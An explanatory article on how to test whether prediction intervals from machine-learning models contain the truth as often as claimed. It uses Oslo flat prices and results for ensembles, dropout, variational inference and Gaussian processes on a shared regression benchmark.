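# How often prediction intervals contain the truth: testing the coverage of uncertainty methods in machine learning

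## What does a 95% prediction interval promise?

A prediction interval is a range that a statistical or machine-learning model gives for one new case, together with a probability that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, a valuation model might give a 95% probability that a flat will sell for between 3.1 and 5.5 million kroner. To check the 95% figure, we can collect many new cases and count the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals, which statisticians call the empirical coverage. The idea is old, but the first large-scale study of it for modern neural networks was *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021). Earlier work had mostly evaluated uncertainty estimates with other scores.

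House prices make a good running example because a sale eventually reveals the true price. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. Banks use automated valuation models to track the value of homes in their mortgage portfolios. The average flat in the data sold for 4.28 million kroner, and the model's typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.62 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval should therefore reach about 1.2 million kroner either side of the estimate.

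Suppose the model values a flat at 4.3 million, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.5 million, and the flat then sells for 5.7 million. This single miss is almost no evidence that the interval was wrong, because a correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty. The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. Under the strict reading given by Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, if the whole experiment were repeated endlessly, each time sampling new data, retraining the network and recomputing the interval, the new outcome would fall inside in 95% of the repetitions. A tester usually has one trained model and a few thousand sales, which allow only a weaker check. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) points out that a guarantee that averages over possible training sets does not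 guarantee the same coverage for the one model that was trained.

A range's coverage can be tested only against a stated probability. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the American property site's guide to its automatic valuations, describes the range given with each estimate as "the span of prices the home could reasonably sell for". This may be useful to a seller, but no number of later sales could prove the range too narrow, because "reasonably" doesn't specify how often prices should fall outside it.

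### Coverage and width

A little notation helps from here on. X stands for the features of a case (for a flat: size, floor, district and so on), Y for its outcome, and C(X) for the interval the model gives. The probability the method claims is the nominal level, written 1 − α, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05. The basic requirement is then

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The left-hand side is the marginal coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, averaged over all the cases the model might be used on. Empirical coverage estimates this probability from a finite set of test cases. Empirical coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage and is a sign of overconfidence, while coverage above that level means the intervals are wider than they had to be.

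The requirement is only that coverage be at least 1 − α, which is easy to meet with uninformative intervals. An interval from zero to a billion kroner contains the price of every flat in Oslo. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes a procedure that ignores the data and returns the whole number line with probability 1 − α and an empty range otherwise. It has exactly the required coverage for every kind of case, but its output gives no information about the value being predicted.

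So coverage needs a second measure, usually width, the length of the interval. Kompa and colleagues express width in standard deviations of the outcome, which lets them compare data sets with different units, while Hjort and colleagues express it as a fraction of the sale price. If two methods have the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals is better. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a crude model can still pass a coverage test. For example, a model without location data would predict the prices of Oslo flats poorly, but its 95% intervals could contain 95% of the prices if they were wide enough.

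### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Statistics has two other kinds of interval that carry the same percentages and look the same on paper.

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average price of all flats with certain features. Suppose 100 comparable flats have sold, and their prices are normally distributed around the average with a known standard deviation of 0.6 million kroner. The 95% confidence interval for the average extends 1.96 × 0.6 / √100, or about 0.12 million, either side of the sample mean. The 95% prediction interval for the next sale extends 1.96 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 1.18 million. With 10,000 sales, the confidence interval shrinks to about 0.012 million either side, but the prediction interval stays at about 1.18 million because more sales don't reduce the variation in individual prices. Anyone who used the confidence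 interval from the 100 sales as a range of likely prices would find only about 15% of new sales inside it.

A Bayesian credible interval expresses a belief. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, updates it on the data, and chooses a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. Haußmann and colleagues explain that a confidence interval varies from one data set to the next while the unknown quantity stays fixed, whereas with a credible interval the data and the interval are fixed and the probability describes the analyst's uncertainty about the quantity. The same reasoning applies to Bayesian intervals for future outcomes.

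A 95% credible interval need not be right 95% of the time. If an analyst starts out nearly certain that Oslo flats sell for about 2 million kroner, their 95% range after a handful of sales will be too low for most flats, even though it follows correctly from the prior and the data. With enough data and a correctly specified model, the influence of the prior fades and credible intervals come to agree with confidence intervals. This result is less helpful for neural networks, because the exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible and practitioners have to approximate it. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the approximation can leave the intervals wrong however much data there is.

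In practice, testers judge Bayesian intervals by how often they contain the truth. Sluijterman and colleagues describe this as common, and Kompa and colleagues do it with several approximate Bayesian methods. This seems fair, because a bank that lends against the lower end of an interval will lose money as often as prices fall below it, whatever the analyst meant by probability.

### Why the interval must cover two kinds of error

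Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from the standard picture of regression, in which an outcome is a function of the features plus noise:

y = f(x) + noise.

Nobody observes f. The model supplies an estimate of it, written f̂, and the error of a prediction then splits into two parts:

y − f̂(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)].

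The first bracket is the noise, the variation in the outcome that more training data would not remove. Uncertainty about it is called noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second bracket is the gap between the true function and the fitted one. Uncertainty about that gap is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Model uncertainty has several causes. The training set is a finite sample, and a different sample would have given a different fit. Training a neural network also involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the data are random. And the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true function.

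For the Oslo flats, the noise includes everything that affected the price but was not among the 17 recorded features. Hjort and colleagues mention the floor plan, the standard of the interior, the weather around the day of the open house and the bidding strategies in the auction. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty can move, because recording the floor plan would let a model learn part of what now counts as noise. Haußmann and colleagues note more generally that what counts as irreducible often depends on the chosen class of models, with quantum randomness as the clearest exception.

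A confidence interval for f(x) has to allow only for model uncertainty. A prediction interval has to allow for noise as well, because both errors contribute to the gap between the estimate and the sale price. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose both are normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million kroner for the noise and 0.3 million for the model error. The total standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.09), about 0.58 million, so a correct 95% interval reaches 1.14 million either side of the estimate. An interval based on the noise alone would reach 0.98 million and contain about 91% of prices. An interval based on the model error alone would reach 0.59 million and contain about 69%. It is easy to leave out the noise with neural networks, because a natural way to express uncertainty is to train several and see how far their predictions disagree,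 and that disagreement reflects some of the model uncertainty but none of the noise.

### Right on average, wrong for some

Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so it can hide differences between groups. Suppose half of all flats are in modern blocks with near-identical layouts and half are in older buildings where every flat is different. If a model's intervals contain the price for 100% of the modern flats and 90% of the older ones, the marginal coverage is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%. But the intervals miss the price of one older flat in ten, twice the overall rate of 5%, and the intervals for modern flats are probably wider than they need to be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a method that always succeeds for a group making up 90% of people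 and never for the remaining 10% still has 90% coverage.

Most users would rather have conditional coverage, which asks for the stated probability at every value of the features:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x.

Conditional coverage is much stronger than marginal coverage, because it implies correct marginal coverage but is not implied by it. No method can guarantee it in general with intervals of useful size without assuming something about the data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore focuses on measuring how close a method with correct marginal coverage comes to correct conditional coverage. A workable compromise is to require the stated coverage within each of a few groups, such as Oslo's city districts.

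The Oslo housing market shows why the gap arises so easily. Average prices exceed 5 million kroner in the north-western districts and are around 3 million further east, and valuation errors tend to grow with the price. The simplest intervals extend the same distance above and below every valuation. If that distance gives the nominal coverage across the whole city, the intervals will tend to be too wide for cheap flats and too narrow for expensive ones. Hjort and colleagues found this pattern by region, with intervals too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others.

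### Old data and new cases

Past data support a coverage claim only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are the standard example. The condition matters most for conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the size of intervals from errors on held-out cases and guarantee marginal coverage for exchangeable data.

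Hjort and colleagues divided their sales at random into training, calibration and test sets, regardless of sale date, which makes the cases exchangeable. They acknowledge that this common practice avoids the problem of how a valuation model performs on later sales. A bank that values a flat in 2018 with a model built on sales from 2016 and 2017 cannot include future sales in its random split. If the market has moved, the bank faces a distribution shift, which means that the new data are distributed differently from the training or calibration data. The features may change (more small flats come up for sale), or the relation between features and outcome may change (the same flat now costs more). In either case, coverage on the new data may differ from coverage measured on the old data.

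### Classification and calibration error

When the outcome is a category, the equivalent of a prediction interval is a prediction set, which is a list of classes with a stated probability of including the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with photographs of a fox squirrel, where harder photographs get longer lists. Kompa and colleagues note that a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis also works from a list of candidates. Marginal and conditional coverage mean the same thing for sets as for intervals, and width is the number of classes in the set. A simple way to build a 95% set is to add classes from most to least probable, according to the model, until their total probability reaches 95%.

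Papers on classifiers more often report expected calibration error than coverage. This measure sorts predictions into bins by the probability the model gave its top class, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In this usual form, it ignores every class below the top one. Coverage depends on all the classes in the prediction set, so spreading probability over similar classes does not reduce it as long as the true class is in the set. Kompa and colleagues argue that considering the whole set also makes coverage less sensitive to wrongly labelled data.

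A classifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose that for each of 100 images, it gives 60% to its first choice, 25% to its second, 11% to its third and the remaining 4% to other classes. The 95% set then contains the first three. If the first choice is correct for 60 images and the second or third for 20, the calibration error is zero but the sets contain the truth only 80% of the time. If the first choice is correct for 80 images and the second or third for 15, coverage is exactly 95% but the calibration error is 20 percentage points.

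## How is coverage measured on a benchmark, and how precise is the result?

To measure coverage, a tester needs cases with known outcomes that the model has never seen. These usually come from a public data set, part of which the tester sets aside before training. The procedure is:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model, and choose all its settings, on the training set alone.
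3. Compute an interval from l to u for each test case, using only its features.
4. Count the test cases whose outcome y lies between l and u, and divide by the number of test cases.
5. Average the widths, u − l, over the test cases.
6. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

Step 4 gives the empirical coverage, which many papers call the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). A single split measures coverage for one trained model. Repeated splits also vary the training data and the random parts of training, but only within one data set.

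### A shared benchmark of ten data sets

Much of the work on neural-network regression follows a protocol from Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. To compare their new training method with existing ones, they chose ten public data sets on subjects from concrete strength to the release years of songs. They randomly split each data set into 90% training data and 10% test data, repeating this for 20 splits of most data sets, but only five of one of the two largest and one of the other. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 for the two largest data sets), and were trained for 40 passes over the data.

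The original paper reported the typical error of the predictions and the log-likelihood, but not coverage. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true outcomes. It depends on both the uncertainty estimates and the accuracy of the predictions. Sluijterman and colleagues give the example of the paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to get uncertainty estimates from one network. Dropout matched or beat the log-likelihood of the methods it was compared with on all ten data sets, but it also had smaller prediction errors on nine of them, so better uncertainty estimates may have contributed little to the result. Kompa and colleagues later measured coverage on nine of the ten data sets, using splits that earlier researchers had made public.

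The protocol spread partly because a fixed set-up lets researchers compare a new method with published results. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), researchers also found it hard to publish without a comparison on these data, because there was no other common benchmark with well-tuned baselines. The paper argues that this distorted the field by favouring methods that suit tiny networks and data with few features (between 4 and 16 in nine of the ten data sets).

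Researchers can safely reuse published results in a comparison only if all the models were trained in the same way. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found several papers in which researchers had trained their own networks until they stopped improving, but compared them with older methods trained for only 40 passes through the data. On the Energy Efficiency data, dropout had an error of 1.66 after 40 passes, 1.08 after 4,000 passes and 0.54 once Mukhoti and colleagues had also tuned its settings. A newer method that had been reported to beat dropout also had an error of 0.54. Coverage comparisons also need matched training, because a better-trained network makes different errors and needs intervals of a different width.

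### Sampling error

Even a correct count is only an estimate. Suppose a trained model's intervals contain the outcome of a new case with probability c. Score each test case 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. This score has mean c and variance c(1 − c). If the n test cases are independent draws, the variance of their average is c(1 − c)/n, so the standard error of the empirical coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/n).

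At 95% coverage this is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 test cases and 0.2 for 10,000. Many of the benchmark's test sets are far smaller. The table applies the formula to one 90/10 split of each data set, using the sizes that Sluijterman and colleagues list.

| Data set | Outcome or subject | Cases | Test cases in one split | Standard error at 95% coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
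| Yacht Hydrodynamics | resistance of sailing yachts | 308 | 31 | 3.9 |
| Boston Housing | house prices in Boston suburbs | 506 | 51 | 3.1 |
| Energy Efficiency | energy efficiency of buildings | 768 | 77 | 2.5 |
| Concrete Strength | compressive strength | 1,030 | 103 | 2.1 |
| Wine Quality Red | wine quality | 1,599 | 160 | 1.7 |
| Kin8nm | movement of a robot arm | 8,192 | 819 | 0.8 |
| Power Plant | hourly electrical output | 9,568 | 957 | 0.7 |
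| Naval Propulsion | propulsion of a simulated naval vessel | 11,934 | 1,193 | 0.6 |
| Protein Structure | properties of protein structure | 45,730 | 4,573 | 0.3 |
| Year Prediction MSD | release year of a song | 515,345 | 51,535 | 0.1 |

One Boston Housing split has 51 test cases, so each counts for about two percentage points and empirical coverage can't be exactly 95%. By the binomial distribution, intervals with a true coverage of 95% would contain 46 or fewer of the 51 outcomes (90%) about 11% of the time, and all 51 about 7% of the time. Intervals with a true coverage of only 90% would still contain 48 or more (94%) about 24% of the time. A single split is therefore enough to identify a method that covers 60% of outcomes, but not to distinguish a good method from a slightly overconfident one. Detecting a shortfall of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 1,900 test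 cases, and only the two largest data sets provide that many in one split.

The formula treats the trained model as fixed. Retraining adds variation, and so does the choice of calibration set for methods that use one.

### Why 20 splits are not 20 tests

Twenty splits of Boston Housing give 1,020 intervals. If these were independent, the formula would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but they come from only 506 cases. The average case appears in two of the 20 test sets, about 12% of cases appear in none, and any two training sets share about 90% of their members. If the model's interval misses an unusual house price in one split, the model will probably miss that price again when the case reappears in a test set.

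*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates the variance of such an average into a part from the random splitting, which shrinks as the number of splits grows, and a part from the random draw of the data set, which more splits do not reduce. For Boston Housing, we can estimate the standard error that would remain after unlimited splits by assuming that whether an interval contains the true value depends on the case and not on the split. The average would then be the same as if we had checked each of the 506 cases once, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/506), or about 1 percentage point.

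A common correction, which the same paper attributes to Nadeau and Bengio (2003), estimates the variance of the average over S splits as

s² × (1/S + q/p),

where s² is the variance of the results across splits, q is the share of cases in the test set and p is the share in the training set. The usual formula has only the first term, 1/S. With 20 splits of 90/10, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.11 instead of 0.05, which makes the standard error 1.8 times as large.

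The correction can change how a result looks. Among other methods, Kompa and colleagues tested last-layer stochastic variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method that treats only the weights in the network's final layer as uncertain. Its 95% intervals had an average coverage of 93.4% on Boston Housing, with a standard error of 0.85 points across the 20 splits. That average is almost two standard errors below the nominal level. With the correction, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points, so the shortfall is only about one standard error. However, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, warns that the correction is approximate and does not create independent data.

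Repeated splits are still worth making. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared 20 random splits, with one training run each, against 20 training runs on a single fixed split. With training sets of 100 cases, the random splits reduced the standard deviation of the measured prediction error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0, depending on the algorithm. Twenty independent data sets could have reduced it by a factor of up to 4.5, the square root of 20.

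### Averages over data sets

Papers often summarise a method by its average coverage over all the data sets, which lets undercoverage on one cancel overcoverage on another. In Kompa and colleagues' results, for example, the last-layer method's 95% intervals covered an average of 95.6% of outcomes over nine data sets, but only 86.5% on Wine Quality and 99.4% on Energy Efficiency. The typical distance from 95%, whether above or below, was 3.0 percentage points, five times the 0.6-point gap between the average and 95%.

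Sampling error can't explain the Wine Quality result, because 86.5% is more than five standard errors below 95%, even with the correction for overlapping splits. On a problem like Wine Quality, intervals would miss nearly three times as often as they should, and the surplus coverage on Energy Efficiency wouldn't make up for that. Coverage for each data set is therefore more informative than the average, and if there is room for only one number, the average absolute gap is better. Coverage that is too high and coverage that is too low can also cancel out within a single data set, as with the modern and older flats earlier.

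### Choosing settings by test coverage

Everything so far assumes that the tester looked at the test outcomes only once, at the end. This matters a great deal for coverage, because it is so easy to adjust. With Monte Carlo dropout, the network makes many predictions for the same case, each with a random selection of its units switched off. A 95% interval is then

average prediction ± 1.96 × √(s² + v),

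where s² is the variance of these predictions and v is the variance of the noise. The user has to supply v. Raising it widens every interval, so a user who doesn't like the coverage can simply increase v until it is right. Sluijterman and colleagues note that by tuning v and the share of units switched off, one can get close to almost any coverage on the data used for tuning.

Suppose a researcher chooses v using the 51 test cases of a Boston Housing split, so that 49 outcomes fall inside their intervals. The paper would report 96% coverage however poor the network was and whichever test set was used, so the figure would show only that v had been chosen to produce it. The true coverage would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, because 51 cases are too few to fix v precisely.

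Tuning is legitimate if it uses only training data. Sluijterman and colleagues chose both settings by coverage on a held-out fifth of the training set. Kompa and colleagues chose theirs by prediction error on validation data rather than by coverage, so their results show what an ordinary user might get. With repeated splits, the tuning has to be redone for each split, because most test cases in one split are training cases in another. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) did this on the shared benchmark. For each of the 20 splits of every data set, it tried 40 values of the noise setting and judged each one by five-fold cross-validation.

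### The interval score

Coverage and width often disagree about which method is better. One method might cover 94% of outcomes with narrow intervals and another 96% with wide ones. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, point out that coverage checks give no direct way to rank rival forecasts. The standard tool for that is the interval score, also called the Winkler score:

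score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval, and a lower score is better. For a 95% interval, α = 0.05 and the multiplier is 40.

Take the Oslo flat from earlier, valued at 4.3 million kroner. Method A gives an interval from 3.1 to 5.5 million and method B gives one from 3.5 to 5.1 million. Their scores, in millions of kroner, depend on the sale price:

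| Sale price | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 + 40 × 0.1 = 5.6 |
| 5.7 | 2.4 + 40 × 0.2 = 10.4 | 1.6 + 40 × 0.6 = 25.6 |

B scores better than A when both intervals contain the price but much worse when its own interval misses, so which is better on average depends on how often B misses. If the valuation errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.6 million, B covers only 82% of prices, and the expected scores are 2.8 for A and 3.6 for B. An interval of 2 million either side would cover 99.9% of prices but would score worse, at 4.0, because its full width of 4 million counts towards the score for every flat.

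The multiplier 2/α, which is 40 for a 95% interval, makes the score favor the right interval. Raising the upper limit u by one krone adds one krone to the width in every case and reduces the penalty by 40 kroner whenever the price is above u. The change improves the expected score if that happens more than one time in 40, or 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best possible 95% interval leaves 2.5% of outcomes on each side. Coverage alone doesn't require this balance. An interval also has 95% coverage if the price falls below it 5% of the time and never above it, but a bank lending against its lower limit would face twice the risk it expected.

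The interval score can also correct a misleading comparison of widths. Suppose half the flats are modern and half are older, and valuation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 million for modern flats and 0.8 million for older ones. One method covers 95% of each kind, with an average width of 1.96 million. Another covers 98.4% of the modern flats and 91.6% of the older ones, which is also 95% overall, with a smaller average width of 1.86 million. However, the second method has a worse interval score (2.43 against 2.34), because its narrower intervals for older flats produce more large misses.

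A single score doesn't show why a method did badly, so Allen and colleagues split the average score into three parts. The first is the score of a forecaster who gives the same well-chosen interval every time, which measures how hard the problem is. The second is how much the method's intervals could improve on that score, and the third is the penalty for limits that are systematically too high or too low. Two methods with equal scores can differ a lot in these parts. If the third part is large, adjusting the limits could improve the intervals without a new model.

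Scores are in the units of the outcome, so averaging them over different problems gives most of the weight to the problems with the largest numbers. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasts by language models, has questions whose answers range from fractions to more than 100,000, so it takes logarithms of the limits and the outcome before scoring. The width then depends on the ratio of u to l, so an interval from 10 to 20 is as wide as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

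### Calibration at every level

A model whose 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes may still have the wrong coverage at the 50% or 80% level. One remedy is to score intervals at several levels together. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends a weighted sum of their interval scores for epidemic forecasts. If the model gives a full probability distribution for each outcome, researchers can also check the coverage of every interval together.

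The check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT value for a test case is the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If a flat sells for a price that the model put at its 97th percentile, the PIT value is 0.97. A central 95% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value lies between 0.025 and 0.975, and a central 50% interval does so when it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. If the model is calibrated at every level, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 10% below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on. In a histogram of PIT values, peaks at both ends indicate intervals that are too narrow, and a hump in the middle indicates intervals that are too wide.

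Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, summarise the departure from an even spread in one number. They take M evenly spaced levels q₁, …, q_M, and average the gaps:

calibration error = (1/M) × Σ |qⱼ − share of PIT values at or below qⱼ|.

For example, if the levels are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the observed shares are 0.18, 0.52 and 0.80, the gaps are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.10, and the average error is 0.067.

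Because the gaps are absolute values, chance can only raise this error above zero. With many levels, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected error of about 0.04 on 51 test cases and 0.01 on 1,000. An error of 0.04 could therefore indicate serious miscalibration on a large data set but be due to chance on a small one. Dheur and Ben Taieb used 57 data sets ranging from 135 to 50,000 cases. For each one, they simulated 10,000 average errors for a perfectly calibrated model and checked how many were at least as large as the error they had observed. They also adjusted for making 57 comparisons, since a few would look significant by chance.

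A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated at every level and still forecast poorly. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with a simulated weather service. Each day has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome varies around that mean with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean and predicts the outcome's true distribution. A second forecaster issues the same forecast every day, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 days, both had almost perfectly even PIT histograms, and so did two other forecasters whose individual forecasts were distorted in ways that cancelled out. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasts should be as concentrated as possible, subject to calibration. The interval score clearly favours the ideal forecaster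 over the second, with expected values of 4.7 and 6.6 respectively for 95% intervals.

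## Do common deep-learning methods reach their stated coverage in regression?

Some do, but others cover far fewer outcomes than they should. Kompa and colleagues computed 95% intervals with seven methods on nine of the benchmark's ten data sets, using 20 splits of each. Averaged over the data sets, Gaussian processes and two forms of variational inference covered about 96% of outcomes, and linear regression covered 94%. Ensembles of neural networks covered 63%, Monte Carlo dropout covered 60%, and a form of dropout that takes less computation covered 18%.

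Kompa and colleagues attribute the low coverage to "overly confident and tight" intervals. The intervals were certainly too tight, but probably because they left out the noise, which is a simpler explanation than overconfidence.

### How each method produces an interval

**Linear regression** predicts the outcome with a weighted sum of the features. With a single feature x, the textbook 95% interval is

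prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here n is the number of training cases, s is the typical size of the errors on them, x̄ is the average of the feature, and t is close to 1.96 when n is large. The 1 under the root accounts for the noise in the new outcome, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the fitted line, which grows as x moves away from x̄. With thousands of training cases, these two terms are close to zero for most new cases, so nearly all the width comes from the noise. The coverage is exact if the true relation is linear and the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere.

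**A Gaussian process** can fit curves of almost any shape. It treats the outcomes of all cases, training and new, as jointly normal, with correlations that depend on how similar the cases' features are. In the version that Kompa and colleagues used, the correlation falls smoothly towards zero as the distance between two cases grows. Given the training outcomes, the distribution for a new outcome is also normal, and a formula gives its mean and variance. For example, suppose that each outcome has variance 1 before we see any data, and that we have one training case, measured without noise. If the new case's outcome has a correlation of 0.9 with the training outcome, its variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance is still 0.99. The intervals are therefore wider far from the training data. Ordinarily, the model also estimates a noise variance and adds it to the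 variance from the formula.

Unlike most Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process needs no approximation in principle, but it is slow on large data sets. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) explain in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that computing time grows with the cube of the number of training cases. Their exact Gaussian process ran out of time on data sets of about 41,000 and 52,000 cases.

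**Stochastic variational inference (SVI)** applies Bayesian reasoning to the weights of a neural network. The exact distribution of the weights given the data is out of reach, so the method replaces it with a simpler one, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Training then adjusts the means and standard deviations of these distributions to minimise

(divergence from the prior) − (average log-likelihood of the training data).

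The first term penalises distributions that move far from the prior or become very narrow, and the second favours weights that fit the data. The method is "stochastic" because it estimates these terms from random batches of data and random draws of the weights. It doubles the number of parameters, since each weight needs a standard deviation as well as a mean (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Last-layer SVI avoids most of this increase by treating only the weights in the final layer as uncertain. For both versions, Kompa and colleagues calculated the interval from the method's approximate variance.

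**The ensemble** consisted of 40 ordinary networks, trained separately, that each predicted a single number per case. The interval ran from the 2.5% quantile of these predictions to the 97.5% quantile, or roughly from the second-lowest to the second-highest. If the middle 38 of the 40 predictions for an Oslo flat ran from 4.2 to 4.4 million kroner, that range would be the interval.

Kompa and colleagues used **Monte Carlo dropout** to make 200 predictions for each case, then discarded the highest and lowest 2.5%. Last-layer dropout works the same way but switches off units only in the last layer.

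### Results on nine data sets

The table gives the average coverage over 20 splits, in per cent. The last row gives the average width, in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Data set | Linear regression | Gaussian process | Ensemble | Dropout | Last-layer dropout | SVI | Last-layer SVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 95 | 98 | 59 | 60 | 19 | 94 | 93 |
| Concrete Strength | 94 | 97 | 59 | 73 | 9 | 96 | 94 |
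| Energy Efficiency | 90 | 89 | 87 | 80 | 26 | 98 | 99 |
| Kin8nm | 95 | 97 | 67 | 80 | 20 | 96 | 96 |
| Naval Propulsion | 94 | 100 | 80 | 92 | 27 | 98 | 99 |
| Power Plant | 96 | 96 | 40 | 43 | 11 | 96 | 96 |
| Protein Structure | 96 | 96 | 41 | 38 | 12 | 96 | 96 |
| Wine Quality Red | 94 | 95 | 39 | 36 | 16 | 91 | 86 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 94 | 97 | 92 | 39 | 21 | 98 | 99 |
| **Average coverage** | 94 | 96 | 63 | 60 | 18 | 96 | 96 |
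| **Average width** | 2.23 | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.55 | 1.29 |

The four methods with good average coverage still had some clear misses on individual datasets. Gaussian processes covered only 89% on Energy Efficiency, about five standard errors below 95% even after correcting for overlapping splits. Their coverage of nearly 100% on Naval Propulsion partly offset this in the average. SVI covered 91% on Wine Quality, and its last-layer version covered even less.

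The order changes when the methods are ranked by their average distance from 95%, whether above or below. Linear regression, the only one of the four with average coverage below 95%, was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, SVI by 2.0, Gaussian processes by 2.5 and last-layer SVI by 3.0. Linear regression's worst result was on Energy Efficiency (90%), probably because a straight line with equal noise everywhere describes those data poorly. The Gaussian process also did worst on that data set.

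Linear regression had reliable coverage but the widest intervals. On Kin8nm, its intervals averaged 3.0 standard deviations wide, compared with 2.4 for the Gaussian process and 1.3 for last-layer SVI, although all three covered between 95% and 97% of outcomes. The network methods captured structure in the robot-arm data that a linear fit missed.

In an early version of their paper, Kompa and colleagues called Gaussian processes the clear winner on coverage. In the published version, they singled out last-layer SVI because it had the narrowest intervals of the methods that averaged at least 95% coverage. This is a fair summary of the averages, but on Wine Quality last-layer SVI's intervals were too narrow. They were 2.4 standard deviations wide, against 3.2 for the Gaussian process, and missed 14% of outcomes instead of 5%. An anonymous reviewer of the paper had warned that widths are not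 directly comparable between methods with different coverage, and suggested adjusting all the methods to the same coverage before comparing their widths.

Interval width also has to be judged against a baseline. If an outcome is normally distributed, a fixed interval 3.9 standard deviations wide covers 95% of cases without using the features. The Gaussian process's intervals on Wine Quality were only about a fifth narrower than that, despite nearly perfect coverage. Dewolf and colleagues make the same comparison for one of their data sets, from a study of school pupils in Tennessee. A 90% interval that ignores the features would be 3.24 standard deviations wide, and an ensemble of networks reduced this only to 2.96.

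### The missing noise

Disagreement between networks reflects model uncertainty but not noise. All 40 networks in the ensemble could predict a price of 4.3 million kroner for a flat, and it could still sell for 5 million because two bidders wanted it.

Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and that the networks' predictions are centred on the true function with a standard deviation of 0.25. A 95% interval based only on the spread of the predictions reaches 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 either side of the centre. If the noise is normal, only 38% of outcomes fall within that range. Including the noise in the interval raises the total standard deviation to √(0.25² + 1²) = 1.03, so the interval reaches 2.02 either side. It then contains 96% of outcomes, or 95% if we allow for the centre being off by a typical 0.25.

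More training data would make the first kind of interval worse. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that model uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. The 40 networks would then make identical predictions, and the interval would shrink to a single point and contain almost no outcomes.

The procedure Kompa and colleagues describe suggests that they left out the noise. They call the 40 networks "vanilla", and an ordinary regression network predicts one number per case without estimating the noise around it. For dropout, they took quantiles of the 200 predictions, whereas the usual formula adds a noise variance v to the variance of the predictions. In their published paper, they say that coverage reflects both noise and model uncertainty, but this can only be true of intervals that include both.

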